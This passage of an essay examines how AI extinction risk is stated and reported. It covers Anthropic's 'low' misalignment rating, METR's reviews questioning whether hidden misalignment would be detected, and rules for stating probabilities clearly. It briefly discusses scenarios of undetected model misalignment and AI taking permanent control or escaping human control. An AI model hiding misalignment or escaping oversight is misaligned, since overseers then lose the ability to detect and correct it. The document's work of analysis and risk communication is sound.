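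The August rating of "low" was an increase, although the word on its own sounds like good news. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported the increase in its headline and attributed it to recent cybersecurity incidents. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the company's individual claims pointed to a "very low" risk, but that it chose "low" because it had become less certain. Both explanations may be right, since the incidents could have caused the uncertainty.

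If so, lower confidence led to a higher rating. That seems to break the agencies' rule of keeping the two separate, but doubt about an argument can justify raising the estimate of a small risk. Suppose a company's safety argument, if sound, implies a 0.01% chance of catastrophe, and there is a 10% chance that the argument is flawed and the true figure is 1%. The overall probability is then 0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 1%, or about 0.11%, which is about 11 times the company's figure.

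The "low" rating has no number attached, and neither do the main claims that support it, which use terms such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely". The rating may describe total expected harm rather than probability, since that is how the report defines risk, according to Mowshowitz. Expected harm depends on how bad a catastrophe would be as well as how probable it is. A 1% chance of a million deaths and a 0.001% chance of a billion deaths both come to 10,000 expected deaths, so they would get the same rating under that definition, although the first is a thousand times as probable as the second.

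A reader who tries to work backwards from the claims doesn't get far. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe misalignment that shows up across many situations and that nobody has found. If they did, it says, catastrophic harm would be "somewhat likely" to be mitigated, roughly meaning that people would prevent it or limit it. Imagine that such misalignment would lead to catastrophe 5% of the time if nobody intervened. Here are two ways to fill in the words:

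| | Chance of hidden misalignment ("very unlikely") | Chance of mitigation ("somewhat likely") | Resulting chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader | 10% | 60% | 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.2% |
| Second reader | 1% | 80% | 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01% |

The two results differ by a factor of 20, although both readers interpreted the words reasonably. The American intelligence scale allows "very unlikely" to mean a probability twice as high as the first reader's. Mowshowitz also rejects the claim about mitigation, because people who have failed to notice a problem are badly placed to limit it. If the chance of mitigation were only 10%, the first reader's result would rise from 0.2% to 0.45%.

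The independent evaluator METR has reviewed several of these ratings. METR (2026) agreed with the company's February claim that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development, but found the evidence for it inadequate. Among other problems, a survey of how staff used the model had too small a sample, and the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". If METR had relied on the report alone, it would probably have disagreed with the rating. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

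In October 2026 METR published a review of the August rating for misalignment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

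A headline saying "Independent reviewers agree that AI risk is low" would be accurate about the likelihood but would omit the level of confidence and the reason the risk is low. The reason affects how long the risk is likely to stay low. If the models are weak, the risk could rise as soon as they become stronger, whereas good safeguards might keep it low for longer.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as "relatively lightweight", and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company had the right to remove passages or veto publication but did neither.

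It also isn't clear how much the reviewers and the company agree. If Anthropic means a 1% chance of catastrophe by "low" and METR means 0.01%, their estimates differ by a factor of 100 even though they approved the same word, as Kent's board did in 1951. Two organisations could also choose "low" and "very low" for the same number and appear to disagree.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. These judgements are consistent, though they could sound contradictory, because an early warning is useful only if it comes before the risk is high.

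The company's ratings can be consistent with Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade, though readers may see a contradiction. Hubinger was an internal reviewer of the 2025 pilot report, which gave a "very low" rating. That report rated one company's models at one time, while his estimate covers every AI system that anyone builds in ten years. Small risks accumulate over generations of models as they do over years. If companies released 12 generations in that time, each with a 1% risk of extinction, which some people would call low, the total risk would be about 11%.

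## Rules for stating and hearing AI extinction risk

Anthropic could have put a number beside the word "low" to show readers roughly what it meant. But a politician who says "5%" may still leave listeners unsure of the outcome, the deadline and the assumptions, so a useful convention has to cover those too. It also needs rules for the people who hear such claims and pass them on.

Nobody has tested rules like these on claims about human extinction. The best-supported rule comes from experiments on climate and intelligence reports. Most of the others are inferences from surveys, arithmetic and recorded misunderstandings.

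### Rules for speakers

| Rule | Main evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Name the outcome in plain words, such as "AI kills every human being" | Paul Christiano's 2023 estimates ran from 11% to 46%, depending on the outcome | Inference |
| Give a deadline | A constant 1% yearly risk comes to about 10% over a decade and 52% by 2100 | Inference |
| State the cause and any assumptions | Experts' forecasts for 2050 were five times as high under rapid AI progress as under slow progress | Inference |
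| Give a number with any probability word | Wintle and colleagues found that numbers in the sentence raised correct readings from 32% to 66% | Tested on intelligence forecasts, and by Budescu and colleagues on climate reports |
| Below 1%, use "1 in X" as well as a percentage | People see "1 in 20" as riskier than "5%" | Inference from research on risk communication |
| State confidence separately | Irwin and Mandel found that confidence levels shift readers' estimates up or down | Researchers have tested the problem but not the solution |
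| If outcomes differ in severity, give a short list with a number for each | Someone who answers 25% for "extinction or disempowerment" may put extinction at 3% or at 25% | Inference |

Mandel and Irwin found that numbers alone worked as well as numbers with words, so a speaker can say "a 5% chance" and leave out "unlikely". Anyone who keeps the word should put the number right after it.

The deadline in a risk estimate should be a date. Listeners have to convert "within the next decade" into a date, and some will get it wrong. "By the end of 2036" is also clearer than "by 2036". Listeners may still overlook the deadline, as some AI researchers may have done when a survey gave them a 100-year deadline.

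A speaker would state a probability of 0.38% as "0.38%, or about 1 in 260". Anyone comparing two risks should use the percentages, because in the "1 in X" form a larger X means a smaller risk.

A speaker who is unsure of an estimate should probably describe the evidence and say that the estimate could be wrong in either direction, rather than say "I have low confidence in that." The speaker could say, "This rests on arguments rather than data, and I could be far too high or far too low." Nobody has tested whether this wording works better.

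Anna, who gave a p(doom) of 3% in the earlier example, could have avoided the confusion by listing outcomes separately: "By 2100, I think there's a 3% chance that AI kills everyone, a 22% chance that people survive but AI takes control for good, and a 15% chance that a few people use AI to set up a permanent tyranny." These outcomes don't overlap, so listeners can add their probabilities. But the choice of outcomes to list can affect people's estimates, as it seems to have done in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Speakers who want to compare estimates should agree on one list first.

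Each item on a list also needs a plain description. AIRO, the Forecasting Research Institute's automated forecasting project, forecasts global catastrophes, disempowerment and smaller harms separately. Some of the smaller harms meet the threshold if they cause either 100,000 deaths or $220 billion of damage. A reader who thinks such a forecast is about deaths alone will overestimate the probability the models assign to that many deaths.

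### Rules for listeners, moderators and reporters

Listeners can prevent many misunderstandings by restating a claim in their own words and asking whether they have it right. Participants in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk had to summarise each other's views and did so well. The project had no comparison group to show how much this helped, so the rule is an inference.

To check what a speaker means, a listener should offer one restatement, ask "Is that right?" and wait for the answer. These details probably matter. Sam Altman never corrected Senator Blumenthal's misreading at the 2023 hearing, perhaps because Blumenthal went straight on to other questions.

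An interview with Dario Amodei shows what can happen without this step. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that Amodei, when asked for his p(doom), said, "I really hate that term", then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". The Forecasting Research Institute described the 25% as a chance of human extinction within the next few decades and linked to the Axios article.

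The institute had some reason to read p(doom) as the chance of extinction, since Axios explained it as the probability that AI destroys humanity. But the article gives no deadline. The interviewer could have asked, "Do you mean a 25% chance that everyone dies, and by when?"

Reporters should also never rank estimates of different outcomes together. The institute broke this rule when it compared Amodei's 25% with its panel's forecasts. A reporter who wants comparable figures should ask everyone the same question. With older figures, it is best to group them by outcome and deadline, and write "not stated" where either is missing.

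Finally, anyone who reports a survey result should quote the question. Asking in a different way changed the college graduates' median estimate of the probability of extinction from 2% to 1 in 30 million. Readers can't allow for a question's wording unless they see it, though no experiment shows that they pay attention to it when they do.

### Rewriting the September 2026 post

The first step is to separate Evan Hubinger's statement about what "we" believe from the personal estimate of more than 10% within the next decade. Only the estimate gives a probability, so it is the part to rewrite.

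The next step is to look for missing parts in what else the speaker said. Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* quotes a follow-up in which Hubinger called the risk from present models low. The worry was superintelligence arising from "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems repeatedly make themselves more capable. That gives the main cause, but several questions remain:

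| Part | What Hubinger wrote | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | AI kills all humans | None |
| Deadline | Within the next decade, so by September 2036 | None |
| Cause | Superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement | Does the figure include people using AI as a weapon? |
| Assumptions | Not stated | Does the figure assume that superintelligence arrives? What does it assume governments will do? |
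| Probability | More than 10% | How much more? |
| Confidence | Not stated | How good is the evidence, and what would change your mind? |

Without the answers, the most complete version faithful to the original is: "I think there is more than a 10% chance that AI will kill every human by September 2036. I'm worried about superintelligence that comes from AI improving itself, not the models we have now."

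A reporter shouldn't guess what a risk figure leaves unstated. If the figure assumes that superintelligence arrives, for instance, the overall probability could be below 10%. The follow-up post also needs to appear next to the original, because many people will never look for it. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon's resignation post, to which Hubinger was replying, drew more than 110 million views.

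The CBS News headline gave a more than 10% chance that AI "could kill all humans", combining the probability from one of Hubinger's sentences with the "could" from the other. Taken literally, that is the chance that AI will be able to kill everyone, which may be much higher than the chance that it will do so. A clearer headline would be "Anthropic researcher sees over 10% chance of AI killing everyone by 2036".

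### A motion to replace "poses an existential threat"

The motion at the 2023 Munk Debate was "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Somebody who wanted to rewrite it would first have to ask the organisers:

- Does "existential" mean only that everyone dies, or does permanent loss of control count too?
- How probable does the outcome have to be to count as a threat?
- By when would it have to happen?
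- Does it count if people use AI to cause it deliberately?
- Should voters assume that companies and governments will work hard to prevent it?

Answers given now couldn't show what the audience had in mind in 2023, so the 64% who voted for the motion at the end supported only its original wording. Organisers of a new debate can choose the answers in advance. One possible motion is:

**"There is at least a 5% chance that AI will kill every human being by the end of 2100."**

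The ballot should explain that deaths count whether an AI system acts against people's intentions or someone uses it as a weapon. It should also tell voters to take into account whatever they expect companies and governments to do about the danger. This would stop one side from assuming a large safety effort while the other assumes none.

A second motion could replace "kill every human being" with "take permanent control of humanity's future while people survive". Priya, who gave extinction a 2% chance and permanent AI control a 6% chance, would vote against the first motion and for the second.

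The 5% threshold is arbitrary. Organisers should choose one that lies between the debaters' own estimates, or the two sides may agree. Almost any threshold would have separated the debaters in a later debate about AI policy, because Max Tegmark gave a p(doom) above 90% and the policy writer Dean Ball gave one below 0.1%.

A yes-or-no vote also puts people who estimate the risk at 4.9% on the same side as people who estimate it at 0.0001%. Organisers could learn more by asking each voter for a probability before and after the debate. The question's format would influence the answers, but using the same format both times would make the change easier to interpret. Any proposal to ban or pause AI development should have its own motion, because people who agree about the risk can disagree about the remedy.

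### Rewriting "experts say 5%"

"Experts say 5%" leaves out nearly everything, so a reader first has to ask which experts said it and what they were estimating. At least four survey results would fit:

| Respondents | What the median expert gave a 5% chance |
|---|---|
| AI researchers, October 2023 | Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, with no deadline |
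| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, by 2100 |
| The same panel | The same catastrophe by 2050, assuming rapid AI progress up to 2030 |
| The same panel | At least five of the world's ten largest economies are authoritarian by 2040, assuming rapid AI progress |

The last result, from the Forecasting Research Institute, is unrelated to extinction, but a careless search for "experts", "AI" and "5%" might still find it.

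If the reporter meant the 2023 survey, they can then replace "experts" with the people who answered the question and "say" with the kind of average, add the outcome, and quote the question's wording. The revised version would read: "In an October 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated how likely it was that future AI advances would cause 'human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species'. The median answer was 5%. The question set no deadline."

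A reporter who needs a probability for extinction alone has to find a different survey. Mentioning that the median was 10% when the question was about losing control of AI would also help warn readers not to put too much weight on the exact figure.

### A shorter version for live use

The full form is too long for some uses. The example near the start, which covered all six parts of a claim about AI extinction risk, has 37 words and would take about 15 seconds to say. That is fine in an interview or a Senate hearing but not in a headline or a heated argument. A shorter version is:

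**"I think there's about a 5% chance that AI kills everyone by 2100, and I could be far too high or far too low."**

This wording keeps the outcome, deadline, probability and confidence but drops the cause and the assumptions. A speaker can safely leave those out if the number is an overall probability covering every way AI might kill everyone. Gowers also leaves out the confidence when he imagines coming to believe there is a 30% chance of AI killing everyone within five years.

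A conditional probability must keep its "if". Nadia's warning began with "If we carry on like this", which a headline writer could easily cut. A condition in the middle of a sentence is harder to cut, as in "I think superintelligence, if anyone builds it, has about a 30% chance of killing everyone by 2100."

Some people have no number in mind. They can say, "I don't know how likely it is that AI kills everyone this century, but I can't rule it out." Listeners should not turn that into a percentage. If a speaker does give a number, a moderator can check it by asking, "Do you mean about a 1 in 20 chance that everyone dies by 2100?"

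### Numbers and false precision

A percentage can make a guess look like a measurement. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that journalists and most other people without technical training will take a figure of 10% for an expert estimate when it comes from someone whose job is to lead alignment science at Anthropic. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Gold objects that there are no past cases to base such an estimate on. Gold wants people who give such numbers to stop, but to keep warning others and explaining what could go wrong.

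Gold is right that a bare percentage can suggest evidence that doesn't exist. But the speaker's job title would impress people even without a number. On reading "Anthropic's head of alignment science warns that AI could kill everyone", one reader may imagine a 1% chance and another a 50% chance, and both may think they have the expert's view. Gold also accepts that subjective probabilities can help people compare and update their beliefs, and public debates need such comparisons too.

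The better remedy is to describe the evidence and round the number. *My P(doom) is 17.42%* (Robins, August 2026) updates an estimate of 3.38% from about a year earlier. Robins had good reason to explain the change, since the new figure was about five times the old one. But when an estimate can move by 14 percentage points in a year, the hundredths of a point are meaningless. "About 17%" or even "somewhere between 10% and 30%" would be just as informative.

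Geoffrey Hinton has shown how to give a number without overstating its reliability. Harford quotes a BBC interview in which Hinton called a p(doom) of 10% "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". A reporter who quotes the first remark should quote the second too.

### Speakers who prefer to be vague

Some speakers benefit from being vague. Coxon claimed that many AI executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. Critics suspect instead that AI companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and bring in rules that favour them, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Vague words suit either purpose, because a phrase like "serious risks" can sound moderate to an investor and frightening to a senator.

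No convention can make speakers be specific, but reporters can show what they leave out. Reporters can ask for an outcome, a probability and a deadline, and then write, for example, "The chief executive declined to say how likely this was." Samuel Marks of Anthropic wrote that employees are generally "more concerned" the more senior they are. A reporter could ask him what probability of extinction the senior staff give, and how many of them he has asked.

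Refusing to answer doesn't prove that a speaker is hiding something, since some people have no estimate and others aren't free to share theirs. A precise answer can also be insincere. Harford retells a story about an astrologer whom King Louis XI of France planned to execute. When the king asked him to predict his own death, the astrologer said he would die three days before the king did. The prediction had a clear outcome and deadline, but the astrologer made it to save his life, and it worked.

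### Other proposals

Isaac King's proposal to drop "p(doom)" fits these rules well, except that King would avoid numbers with listeners who don't understand probability. *Stop talking about p(doom)* also suggests getting people used to probabilities on uncontroversial subjects first, for example by saying "60% I'll go to the party tonight". That seems harmless and might make numbers about AI sound less strange, but it would take years to have much effect on public debate.

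*In partial defence of p(doom)* recommends keeping the term as a quick way to find a disagreement worth discussing. If an AI developer at a leading company gives a figure below 1%, the essay's approach is to assume they probably don't know the arguments and explain the situation to them. If the figure is 80%, the approach is to talk to them about what to do instead. Someone who regularly interviews people about AI risk has made a similar case. More than a third of their guests don't accept that the probability is between 10% and 90%, so asking for a number quickly reveals a large disagreement.

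Asking for someone's p(doom) can work as an opening question, as long as the next question is "What do you mean by doom?" The figure they give is a poor test of what they know. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration knew the arguments well, and most of them still gave figures below 1%.

An advantage of forecasting smaller harms is that people can check the results. Americans reported losing nearly $21 billion to cybercrime in 2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast this figure for later years. The median expert forecast for 2026 was $25 billion if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. For 2031, the forecasts were $46 billion and $70 billion. The FBI's annual figures will show how accurate these forecasts were, but not how much of the loss was due to AI.

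Even these questions can mislead anyone who reads only the answers. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The order didn't count because Anthropic had already released them, though a reader who saw only the forecast might think it did.

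Small harms also help us judge extinction risk only if they are connected to it. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tested a way of finding such connections. They interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to produce 75 forecasting questions relevant to the debate about AI risk. AI forecasters could now answer a long list of such questions cheaply. Alexander notes that hiring a team of superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks.

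Another option is to discuss scenarios without giving probabilities. Harford describes a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast world demand for computing power but gave little thought to which machines would supply it. Even a perfect forecast of demand would not have helped the company foresee laptops and games consoles. Similarly, a government can't tell from "a 5% chance that AI kills everyone" whether to guard against engineered viruses or against AI systems that escape human control.

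Scenarios are better than probabilities for working out what to prepare for, but they don't show how much to spend. Their detail can also make a danger seem more probable than it is. So a speaker who describes how AI might cause extinction should also say how likely extinction is overall, and that the scenario is only one way it could happen.
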